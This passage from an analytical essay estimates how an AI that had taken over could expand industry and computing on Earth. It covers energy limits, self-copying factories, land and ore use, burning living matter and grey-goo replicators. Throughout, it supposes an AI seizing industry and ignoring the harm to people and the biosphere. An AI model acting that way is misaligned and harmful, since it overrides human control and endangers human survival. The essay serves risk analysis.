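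Computing that would take 10 PW today would take 30 TW at the estimated limit of ordinary chips and only 12 GW at the Landauer limit, which is less than a quarter of what data centres already draw. An AI that needed a fixed amount of computing, however large by present standards, might therefore never warm the planet noticeably. If it sought as much computing as it could get, it would still use the full 10 PW, and at the Landauer limit it would do 800,000 times more computing with that power than is possible today.

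### Why efficiency doesn't cap power use

Power use is the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy per operation. It falls only if efficiency improves faster than demand for operations grows, and so far demand has grown faster. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 1% of data centres' electricity. But people now use AI for video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

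Hardware sales show the same pattern. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Efficiency is improving by only 40% a year, so the power needed to run each quarter's chips is still growing about 1.8-fold a year.

Reversible computing would weaken the link between computing and power without breaking it. Suppose n identical chips each run at speed f, and the energy per operation is proportional to f, as in the adiabatic formula. Total output is R = n f, and total power is P = a n f², where a is a constant, so

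R = √(n P / a)

Doubling the power raises output by 41%, and so does doubling the number of chips. An AI with plenty of chips would run them slowly, but more power would still increase its output until the chips reached their top speed.

A goal that extra computing barely advances would limit an AI's power use. An AI that wanted a single proof could switch off most of its machines once it had one. It might still have a reason to check its work again, as Bostrom's paperclip-counting agent always does. But each check adds less certainty than the one before, so even a small drawback to checking would eventually outweigh the benefit.

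A shortage of chips would also hold power use down. The IEA reports a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which it expects to last until at least the end of 2027. It also reports delays in grid connections and gas turbines. Ho and colleagues note that in 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. When chips cost ten times as much as their power, buyers have little reason to run them slowly to save energy. If automated factories made chips cheap, energy would become the main cost and efficiency would matter much more. But total power use would probably rise, because there would be far more chips to run.

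### Whether an AI would chill Earth

Since the Landauer limit falls with temperature, some writers suggest an AI would want a colder planet. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article from the educational site AISafety.info, lists "cooling our environment close to absolute zero for efficient computing" among the things that might best serve an AI's long-term goals.

Refrigeration can't deliver this saving. Suppose a computer at temperature T_c sits in surroundings at a higher temperature T_h. Erasing a bit at the limit takes k T_c ln 2, which is indeed less than before. But the heat now has to move from a cold place to a warm one, and even a perfect refrigerator needs work to do this:

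refrigerator's work = k T_c ln 2 × (T_h − T_c) / T_c = k (T_h − T_c) ln 2

Adding the two amounts gives

k T_c ln 2 + k (T_h − T_c) ln 2 = k T_h ln 2

Cooling a computer with a perfect refrigerator doesn't change the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At 3 K in a 300 K room, the erasure itself takes a hundredth of the energy it would take at room temperature, and the refrigerator uses the other ninety-nine hundredths. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, model a perfect refrigerator that erases memory by cooling it, and also find that the work depends only on the temperature of the place that receives the heat. Real refrigerators need more work than perfect ones, so cooling a computer that runs at the Landauer limit would increase its total energy use.

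Cold helps machines far from the limit, because some devices work only when cold and others leak less current. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports a superconducting memory bit that runs at an estimated five times the limit at −269 °C, with a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Large helium refrigerators use roughly 250 watts to remove one watt at that temperature, which would cut the advantage to about 4,000-fold. The refrigerator has to cool only a well-insulated box. The 2026 article by DeBenedictis mentions a US defence programme that aims for a 25-fold gain from running ordinary transistors at 77 K (−196 °C), the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

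A computer at the limit could save energy only by dumping its heat somewhere colder, and Earth's range of temperatures is small. Moving it from a 27 °C site to a polar one at −50 °C would lower the minimum energy by about a quarter. At today's efficiencies, engineers care little about this saving. NVIDIA lists an inlet temperature of 45 °C for its Rubin racks, because warm coolant can shed heat to outside air without a chiller.

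Chilling the whole planet would require blocking sunlight. Even then, heat from Earth's interior would keep the surface at about 36 K, and the computers would add more. With no sunlight and no greenhouse effect, 10 PW of computing spread over the globe would hold the surface at about 136 K, where each joule would erase 2.1 times as many bits as at 288 K. An AI able to shade a planet could presumably put computers in places that are already cold, such as permanently shaded craters on the Moon, some of which are below 40 K.

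An AI that needs to compute quickly would do better to run at a higher temperature. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that if a body of fixed size can lose heat only by radiation, the number of bits it can erase each second rises as P^(3/4), where P is its power. Doubling the power heats the body, so each erasure takes more energy, but the body still erases 68% more bits per second. Running cold is therefore better for an agent that is short of energy and has plenty of time.

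The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, also gives an AI little reason to prevent warming. Warming of 6 K would raise the limit by about 2%, and warming of 42 K, which would bring the surface to 330 K, would raise it by 15%.

### Waiting for a colder universe

An agent could get more computing from the same energy by waiting for the universe to cool. Radiation left over from the Big Bang fills space at 2.7 K, and its temperature falls as space expands. Sandberg and colleagues propose that an advanced civilisation would gather resources and then lie dormant until the radiation is far colder. They call this aestivation, the summer counterpart of hibernation, and offer it as a possible reason why nobody has seen signs of aliens. In about 1.4 trillion years the temperature reaches its minimum, near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, where in principle a joule would erase 10³⁰ times as many bits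 as it does now. Converting Earth's mass entirely into energy then would power more computing than converting the mass of the whole observable universe would today.

A civilisation that followed this plan would give off very little heat in the meantime. It might also leave the Sun as it is. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a civilisation that could later convert matter into energy would lose little by letting stars keep shining.

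Charles Bennett, who showed how to compute without erasing, and his colleagues reply that the proposal counts the wrong resource. Erasing bits uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of its maximum disorder, rather than energy as such. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error whatever the temperature of space.

They illustrate this with two bodies at different temperatures. An engine driven by the heat flowing between them can power a device that moves disorder from the computer's memory into the colder body. This continues until the two temperatures are equal, and no heat has to go into space. The number of bits erased depends only on how far the bodies were from equilibrium at the start, so waiting doesn't increase it. Sandberg's argument works only for an energy store that can supply work but can't absorb disorder, and the present universe is full of matter that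 can absorb it.

By this reasoning, until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a uniform temperature, it has no incentive to wait, and the cooling of space gives it another reason to expand. Even matter with no useful energy left could form the walls of a container that traps today's radiation, which would become a source of power as the sky outside grew colder.

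## How fast self-reproducing industry could grow

An AI that wanted ten petawatts of computing would first have to build the power stations, mines and factories needed to make and run it. Industry grows slowly today partly because a company that builds a second factory has to find people to run it. If robots under AI control could do every job in a factory, including making more robots, industry could put almost all of its output into copying itself. Its growth would then depend on how quickly the machines could build more machines.

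### Estimating growth without workers

The most detailed estimates come from Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, for example how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The tables cover about 400 industries and date from 2017, so they describe methods that already work at full scale. He adds figures for the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

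Binder then replaces the workers. He assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does about $260,000 worth of work a year, because it works nearly around the clock at $30 an hour. It pays for itself in about six weeks. The computers that do the thinking pay for themselves even sooner, if a middling estimate of the human brain's computing power is right. Next he sets household consumption to zero, so that all output goes into running, repairing or enlarging industry. Finally he looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest without any of them running short. In symbols,

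x = A x + D x + g B x

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. A gives the materials and services used per unit of output, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment and buildings an industry needs to make one unit a year. The largest growth rate g that satisfies the equation is called the Von Neumann rate.

Suppose an economy makes only machines, and half of each year's output goes into materials and a tenth into repairs. The remaining 40% can enlarge the stock of machines. If making one unit a year takes half a unit of installed machinery, the stock grows at a rate of g = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 per year. Growth compounds continuously, so the stock doubles in 0.69 / g years, or about ten months here.

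| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Free labour, plants run around the clock | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers at realistic cost, around the clock | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, without offices, driver's cabs and other things only people need | 1.15 | 7 months |
| The same, with electricity from present-day solar farms in place of fossil fuels | 0.48 | 17 months |

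None of these rates accounts for construction time. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds delays for each industry, based on the fastest construction achieved so far, which lowers the rate from 1.15 to 0.88 per year. It also considers ways to speed up growth without new technology, such as flimsier buildings and older, more labour-intensive ways of making steel. Binder is less sure of these changes, but his central estimate after including them is between 1 and 2 per year.

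Growth would slow if people consumed some of the output. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months. An AI that had taken control of industry and had no interest in consumers could reinvest their share too.

Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy doesn't produce the mix of goods that would grow fastest. Machinery is about 1% of US output and would be 17% in that mix. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a scenario in which investors fund a separate robot industry that reinvests everything it makes. Binder finds that total output would double in about twelve years even if they put in only 0.1% of national income each year.

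### A solar plant built to copy itself

Power is the slowest part of the economy to reproduce, especially if it comes from solar farms. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to produce the energy used to build it. An industry's growth rate can't exceed one divided by this time, even if building everything else takes no energy. Binder's tables give present-day solar power a payback time of about 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 per year. By comparison, steelworks need less than three weeks to make the steel required to replace themselves.

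Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. An industry that doubles every few months benefits little from such a long life, so Binder calculates how quickly solar power could generate the energy used to build it if every part were made to last one year. His panel is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, held down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light well even when very thin. At a sunny site it averages 40 watts per square metre over day and night, and it generates the energy used to make it in little more than a day.

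A factory also needs cables, converters, batteries for the night and a transmission line from the solar field. With storage and 1,000 km of transmission, the payback time rises to 10.4 days, and nearly two thirds of the energy goes into the electrical equipment. The batteries, which run on iron ore and air, lose almost half the energy put into them but take very little energy to make.

Factories take energy to build too, and fast growth makes this harder to recover. In an industry that grows at rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so it has had little time to earn back the energy inside it. Binder's growth limit therefore satisfies

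g × (T + K g) = 1

where T is the payback time of 10.4 days and K measures the energy tied up in 36 kinds of plant. Aluminium smelters contribute the most. With K at 154 square days, g comes to 0.054 per day, which means a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to build plants, heat their furnaces and move materials through them raises this to 16 days.

This design exists only on paper. Nobody yet makes such perovskite cells in bulk, and the battery's catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, while the design needs it to last a year. Binder used the AI model Claude to size the factories and estimate each one's construction time. As a check, he repeated the calculation with factories as heavy as today's and got a doubling time of 32 days before delays. The result therefore depends more on the lightweight power system than on the lightweight factories.

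### Chips, robots and waiting time

The 16-day figure is a limit on how fast the power supply could double, and it leaves out most of what the power would run, including robots, vehicles and advanced chips. These have longer supply chains than solar film, and Binder thinks they could plausibly hold growth back more than energy does. He also finds that even free energy would raise the growth rate of today's economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then become the limit.

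An advanced chip takes about 90 days to produce, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. An industry that doubled every 16 days would grow almost fiftyfold before it finished its first batch of chips. If AI cut the production time to 30 days, as Binder assumes, the industry would still nearly quadruple in that time.

The essay also has a simple formula for the effect of delays. If machines can produce copies of themselves at rate a, but each copy takes a time τ to start work, then

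g = a e^(−gτ)

A three-month delay lowers a growth rate of 1.15 per year to about 0.9. Without delays, the minimal solar design grows at a rate of 20 per year. The same three-month delay lowers that to 5.3 and lengthens the doubling time from 13 days to about 48 days. When growth is this fast, halving the cost of a machine speeds growth much less than halving the delay.

In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought cutting-edge chip production could plausibly be the main bottleneck even for an economy that doubled once a year, but doubted that it would prevent fairly fast growth. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, and that building more chip plants can make up for long waits. He added that he had not studied the question in detail. His reply is reasonable for a doubling time of a year, when a 90-day wait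 means less than a fifth in lost growth, but much weaker for a doubling time of 16 days.

### Three stages of growth

Binder asks how fast growth could be once everything is automated. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also covers what happens before and after that point. They expect AI to automate thinking before physical work, because thinking tasks have more data and fewer real-world complications. At first, people would do the physical work while AI told them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so an AI could watch and advise them on the job. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. They round the combined gain to tenfold.

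This gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. But if power use rose in proportion to output, humanity would use 200 TW before any factory ran without people.

The second stage begins when robots can do all physical work, including building robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar put the first doubling time at about a year, using two rough methods. The first compares the value US manufacturers produce each year with the value of their equipment and buildings, which suggests about two years. They shorten this to about a year because AI would manage the factories better. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. This is too short because the industry would also have to build new factories, and building them in weeks would be very expensive. After corrections, the second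 method also gives about a year.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, and if robots cost half as much, the same factories can make twice as many. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines would build almost anything physics allows. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and Forethought suggests from such examples that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* thought this too slow, and saw no reason to treat what animals can do as the limit of what a superintelligence could build. But industry has to do things that flies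 don't, such as smelting metal and sending electricity across a continent. Binder's limit for ordinary solar technology is also a doubling time of days to weeks, and he argues that nanotechnology would face much the same constraints if it stored power overnight and moved it long distances.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that Earth could support 100 trillion robots if 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet powered them and each used 100 watts, as a human body does. Together the robots would use 10 PW, which is the simple formula's threshold for ecological collapse if all of it is added heat. Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate that doubling times would fall to a few hours before the robot population reached that size. However, that extrapolation starts from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and assumes a billionfold increase. World energy use has to grow only 500-fold to reach 10 PW, so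 the power industry would have far less time to learn.

### Reasons growth might be slower

Many economists doubt that anything like this will happen soon. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5% is a more reasonable guess. They describe themselves as very bullish on AI, but they expect its effect on growth to come with "long and variable lags".

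Binder accepts that organisations will need time to adapt but expects this to delay fast growth by only a few years. He argues that AI workers would join firms much as skilled employees do, which is easier than adopting a new machine. The two positions overlap more than they seem to, because Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and they forecast GDP, while Binder counts physical output and declines to convert it into GDP because prices would change too much. An economy could grow at 5% a year for fifteen years and then begin doubling every year.

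Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That growth would transform living standards but wouldn't cause a climate catastrophe, since twenty times today's power use is 400 TW, which would warm Earth by about a quarter of a degree. The same workforce could support 10 PW only if no more than one task in 500 needed a human. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by the time they limited growth.

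Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review nine objections to the claim that AI could raise growth to 30% a year or more. They use a simple model in which people can build digital workers as they build machines. At the computing prices they use, the hardware to match one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, output in the model grows by more than 30% a year if society saves at least a fifth of it. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century. Regulation might prevent it, and so might shortages of inputs that are hard to accumulate quickly, such as land, energy and capital.

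Stopping growth entirely would require lasting agreement between countries, which Erdil and Besiroglu doubt regulators could maintain. Binder similarly argues that if one state banned the robots, another would profit by allowing them. Regulation might well slow growth while people are in charge, but it would not slow an AI that had already taken over.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that the economic models predict explosive growth because they assume that adding more machines and digital workers never brings diminishing returns. It also argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving the equivalent of China's empty cities.

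This is a good reason to doubt that a market economy would grow at the Von Neumann rate, but it doesn't apply to an AI that wants the factories for its own purposes. A comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares this to building automated factories on an alien planet, where the number of factories doesn't depend on whether the local animals want the products. States in an arms race might also build without regard to consumers.

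Diminishing returns are a more serious problem for Binder's method, which assumes that doubling every input doubles output. That is roughly true of factories, but nobody can double the supply of land or good ore. Binder tests the effect of this limit by increasing the equipment that mining and drilling need for the same output. If they needed five times as much, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.50, and oil and gas would account for about 70% of the loss. More realistic increases for metals alone lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is the first resource to run short, and building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining supply.

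None of this establishes how likely fast growth is. The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is a fair reading, because the input-output tables describe what an economy of machines could do if someone had the robots, the AI to run them and a reason to reinvest everything.

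### From twenty terawatts to ten petawatts

Power use would have to double nine times to grow from 20 TW to the 10 PW threshold. The table shows how long this would take at the growth rates above.

| Growth of power use | Doubling time | Time from 20 TW to 10 PW |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal solar design, with delays | 16 days | 5 months |
| Present methods | 7 months | 5 years |
| Present methods, with construction delays | 9 months | 7 years |
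| Electrified with present solar | 17 months | 13 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 24 years |
| 4.5% a year | 16 years | 140 years |

Warming feedbacks lower the threshold to about 4 PW and shorten each time by a little over one doubling time. The last row uses the middle of the range that Moll and Imas favour and assumes energy use grows as fast as GDP. Energy use has usually grown more slowly than GDP, so 140 years is probably too short.

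The five-year figure assumes an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. If the first two doublings took six years, as in Binder's transition model, and the other seven followed at a continuous growth rate of 1.15 per year, all nine would take about ten years from the day robots could do everything. Learning could shorten this. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in size, which is within the range Davidson and Hadshar expect, an industry that began with a doubling time of one year would finish all nine doublings in a little over five years.

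Even the slower of these industrial growth rates would leave little time to react. At 0.48 per year, an industry would grow from 5 PW, half the threshold, to 10 PW in 17 months. By the simple formula, 5 PW would eventually warm the planet by about 3 K, but the ocean would delay much of that.

Solar panels on the ground can't take waste heat to 10 PW, however fast they multiply. At 40 watts per square metre, Binder's film would produce about 6 PW of electricity if it covered all the land on Earth. Even if panels that reflect 5% of the light covered the oceans and ice sheets too, the added heat would be only about 7 PW. The five months in the table therefore show how fast the industry could grow, but one that relied on ground solar would run out of land before it reached 10 PW. Starting from one gigawatt of solar film, it would cover the land after 22 to 23 doublings, which would take about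 a year at 16 days each.

To release 10 PW of heat, an industry would have to burn fuel or bring in power from space. Coal could supply enough energy to reach that level once. An industry growing at 1.15 per year would have released about 2.7 × 10²³ joules by then, which would require burning about 8 trillion tonnes of carbon. That is most of the coal in the lower of Freitas's estimates and about nine times the carbon now in the air. If all the carbon dioxide stayed in the atmosphere, it would trap more heat than the machines gave off until power use reached 4 or 5 PW.

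Nuclear power has no such side effect, but large plants take so long to build that Binder leaves it out of his fastest designs. He expects fusion plants to take even longer. He finds that an economy running on fission could grow at 0.50 per year at the costs he projects for 2030, and would release 10 PW of heat after about 12 years. It would be generating only a little over 3 PW of electricity by then, because reactors also lose heat at the plant.

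## Land, ores and living matter

An industry running on ground solar power would run out of land before its heat became the main danger. At 40 W/m², Binder's thin film would need 500,000 km², the size of Spain, to supply the 20 TW that humanity uses now. One petawatt would take 25 million km², about the size of North America. All the land on Earth, including mountains and ice sheets, would provide 6 PW, and overnight storage and 1,000 km of transmission would use up a third of that.

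An industry that burned fuel would need much less room. If its reactors, factories and data centres together used a kilowatt per square metre of site, 10 PW would fit in an area the size of Canada. Such an industry would overheat the planet while most of the land was still not built on.

### Covering the land

About 28 million km² of land is desert, bare rock or other barren ground. Solar panels there could supply 1.1 PW, or 55 times the 20 TW humanity uses today, without displacing farms or forests. But fewer than two and a half further doublings would cover all land. If power doubled every 16 days, as in Binder's minimal solar design with storage and 1,000 km of transmission, that would take under six weeks. With present-day solar farms, which allow a doubling every 17 months, it would take about three and a half years.

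Farmland might not be the last land covered with panels, because long power lines take a lot of energy to make. With storage, Binder's energy payback time rises from 4.8 days when the panels are 100 km from the factory to 10.4 days at 1,000 km and 28 days at 3,000 km. An industry that still relied on existing factories would therefore have reason to put panels near them, where much of the land grows food. It could build later factories in the desert beside the panels.

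Crops cover about 16 million km², enough land for 640 TW of solar panels. Plants under an opaque sheet of panels would die within weeks, and the world's grain stocks would last about four months. Forests and grasslands would die the same way if covered, followed by the animals that live in them.

The warming would come more slowly, because the ocean would delay most of it for years, and people would run out of food long before then. Sunlight reaching the land averages about 185 W/m², and the ground, including snow and ice, reflects about a quarter of it. Panels that reflect only 5% would absorb some 37 W/m² more, or 5.5 PW over all land. Clouds and air would have caught part of that light on its way out anyway, so the real addition is perhaps 4 PW. By the energy-balance formula, this would warm the planet by 2.4 K, or by about 6 K with ordinary feedbacks. The land would warm more than the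 average, because panels don't cool the ground by evaporating water as leaves do.

Panels over the whole ocean could yield up to 14 PW and would add little heat, because open water is already almost as dark as they are. Farming on land could continue, and only a few percent of the calories people eat come from the sea. But waves, salt and storms would make the panels harder to maintain than on land, and Binder's stapled film would need a different mounting.

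Much of the sea's life would still die. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimate in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that the sea's living matter contains only 6 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with 470 billion on land. Yet photosynthesis produces about as much new living matter at sea as on land, because the sea's tiny algae grow and die within days. These algae and the sea's other producers contain about 1 billion tonnes of carbon and support animals and microbes containing 5 billion. Shading the whole ocean would therefore destroy about 1% of the world's living matter but cut off about half of its food supply.

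### Which elements would run short

Solar power also needs metals and other elements. The table gives the amounts Binder calculates for his complete power system. "Reserves" are deposits that companies could mine profitably today. The last column shows the reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | Millions of tonnes for 18 TW | For 100 TW | For 1 PW | For 6 PW | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
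|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1.1 PW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | 1.6 PW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3.2 PW |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | never on land |
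| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | never on land |

At 18 TW, slightly less than humanity uses now, none of the nine would run short. The copper needed is less than the world mines in a year. Caesium and iodine, which both go into the perovskite layers, run short first, at only three or four times today's power use. Binder thinks other designs could do without caesium. Seawater contains at least 90 billion tonnes of iodine, though it would cost more to extract.

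Binder's own table implies that copper reserves would run out with less than a fifth of the land covered by panels, though he writes that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land. Even the 1.5 billion tonnes he lists as resources, a broader count that includes deposits nobody can yet mine at a profit, would last only to 1.7 PW.

A copper shortage probably wouldn't stop the industry. Most of the copper carries current, and aluminium can do that too. An aluminium wire with the same resistance weighs about half as much and takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to make, so the switch would require almost no extra energy, though converters would be bulkier. Aluminium is also the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, at about 8%. Binder told Moorhouse that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier, and for solar power he seems to be right, although every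 substitution would take time to develop. The table leaves out robots and chips, which need a longer list of elements.

The total mass is also feasible. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, find that people now add about 30 billion tonnes a year to the world's stock of buildings, roads and other objects, most of it concrete and gravel. The nine elements needed for a 6 PW system weigh about 194 billion tonnes, which equals about six and a half years of additions at that rate.

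Fuel would be a tighter limit for nuclear power. With ordinary reactors, a fission industry releasing 10 PW of heat would use more than 500 million tonnes of uranium a year. Known deposits hold about 8 million tonnes, less than a week's supply. The industry would need breeder reactors, which get at least 60 times as much energy from each tonne, or uranium extracted from seawater, which contains about 4.5 billion tonnes.

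### Whether living matter is worth burning

Surveys of living matter can be used to check a figure Soares gave from memory, that burning the biosphere would release about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area.

Elhacham and colleagues put the dry mass of all living things at 1.1 trillion tonnes. Most of it is wood, which yields about 19 million joules per kilogram, so burning everything would release about

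1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg × 1.9 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 2 × 10²² J

The land's share of this energy is about 120 million joules per square metre. Sunlight delivers about 16 million joules per square metre of land each day, so the energy stored there equals seven or eight days of sunlight. Freitas compared about 100 million joules per square metre in living matter with 10 million from eight hours of midday sun, which gives the tenfold figure that Soares remembered.

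An AI could not collect all of this. According to Bar-On and colleagues, about 60% of living matter is above ground. Most of the rest is roots, or microbes in the soil and far below it. Fresh living matter is also half water, and drying it would take about an eighth of the energy it holds.

The energy stored in living things still equals about 33 years of humanity's energy use. An AI that had just taken over might find forests useful as fuel, but fossil fuels would be better. Fossil fuel reserves hold about twice as much carbon as all living things, and known resources hold at least 14 times as much, concentrated in deposits rather than spread over continents.

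A larger industry would gain less from burning living matter. If power stations turned 40% of the heat into electricity, the living matter on a square metre would yield 48 million joules, once. Binder's film would yield that much from the same area every two weeks. To burn all living matter in a month, an AI would need about 2.7 PW of generating capacity, and an industry with that many power stations would already have another way to run them. An AI that had enclosed the Sun would collect as much energy in 55 microseconds as it could get from all living matter.

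In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calls the gain from harvesting the biosphere "a rounding error" compared with the time an AI would save by ignoring its industry's damage to the climate. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI by closer to a month than a year. To an industry that already covered the land with solar panels, the fuel would be worth at most two weeks of power, and only if harvesting, drying and burning everything took no resources. Two weeks is not obviously tiny beside a month, but the real gain would be smaller. Soares's narrower point still holds, because an indifferent AI would burn living things wherever the fuel was worth the work of collecting it. It might also burn them simply because it was clearing a forest for panels.

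The same surveys show how little material an AI would gain by using people's atoms. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all human bodies together contain about 60 million tonnes of carbon. Fossil fuel reserves contain about 17,000 times as much. Burning every human body would yield less energy than Earth absorbs from the Sun in half a minute. Elhacham and colleagues note that almost everything people have built came from rock and minerals rather than living matter. An AI's demand for land would therefore threaten people far more than its demand for the material in their bodies.

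### Machines that consume living matter

In ecophagy, self-copying machines would turn living matter into more of themselves. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, described the danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and it became known as "grey goo". Freitas's 2000 paper was the first attempt to work out its physical limits.

Freitas argues that living matter would attract such machines because it supplies both carbon and energy. It is about 23% carbon by weight, compared with about 0.03% for rock in the Earth's crust. Ordinary rock also contains very little usable energy, so he doesn't expect the machines to consume it.

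Forethought notes that small things have more surface for their mass, so they can take in material faster. Freitas puts the shortest plausible copying time for a self-copying machine at about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If every copy immediately began copying itself and copying speed were the only limit, the descendants of a single machine could use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours.

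Self-copying machines that drifted on the wind would need about a month to spread around the world from one place. Waiting for enough sulphur could also make copying up to 41 times slower, because the designs Freitas examined contain far more of it than living things do.

Heat is the most important limit in the paper. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machines gives off about 100 million joules. If the surface had to stay at or below 300 K, the machines would reach the heat limit when they weighed 50 million tonnes, 0.001% of his figure for all life. Their heat output could not rise after that, so they could build only a fixed mass each day, and every doubling would take twice as long as the last. The remaining 17 doublings would take seven months instead of half an hour. Even if the surface were allowed to reach the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12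 days. In his 20-month scenario, the machines give off about 10 PW.

These times are probably too long. Bar-On and colleagues count half as much carbon in living things as Freitas did, which would halve the times. Freitas's machines would also need more energy than the living matter they consume contains. At 100 million joules per kilogram, they would have to burn about five kilograms of dry wood for each kilogram they built. Without another source of power, they could turn only about a sixth of living matter into machines and would burn the rest. Freitas acknowledges that chemical energy alone might not be enough to convert everything, and that the biosphere would still lose the unconverted carbon. But if the machines had only chemical energy, the total heat could not exceed the 2 × 10²² joules in living matter, about 4% of what his calculation assumes. At 10 PW, they would run out of fuel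 in 24 days, after warming the upper ocean by little more than a tenth of a degree.

The machines would need sunlight to convert everything, so they would face the same limit as a solar industry. In one of Freitas's scenarios, machines that live on bare rock collect sunlight over all land for eight hours a day at 30% efficiency. That averages 40 W/m², or 6 PW in total, the same as Binder's figure. Freitas calculates that they would take 2.6 years to build a mass equal to that of all living things.

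Freitas concludes that defenders would have time to respond, and he recommends watching for the heat with infrared satellites. According to the later book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, his view is that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop. His conclusion assumes that people still control the satellites and the defences. A month's warning would be of little use if an AI had already taken over.

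Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Freitas says it would be hard to make and very unlikely to arise by accident, since it would have to survive outdoors and digest every kind of living matter. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that machines could never place atoms one by one, because their "fingers" would be too thick and would stick to the atoms they held. Drexler replied that living cells already build complicated molecules without such fingers. Bacteria show that microscopic self-copying is possible, but a shortage of food or some nutrient often stops it.

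Drexler later came to think that nobody would have a reason to build runaway replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarises a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They argue that a factory the size of a desktop printer, with tiny parts that don't copy themselves, would make products more simply and efficiently than a swarm. He calls grey goo "an obsolete distraction" and regrets giving it such a catchy name, but he also says that it wouldn't violate physical law. He worries more about what people would deliberately do with the technology while competing with one another.

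The argument about efficiency also applies to an AI. It could get carbon by sending ordinary machines to a coal seam, and a sheet of solar film would soon give it more energy than the plants underneath. It would have a reason to release replicators only if it wanted living things gone, or if swarms turned out to need far fewer resources than factories.

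## Whether machines would change or remove the air

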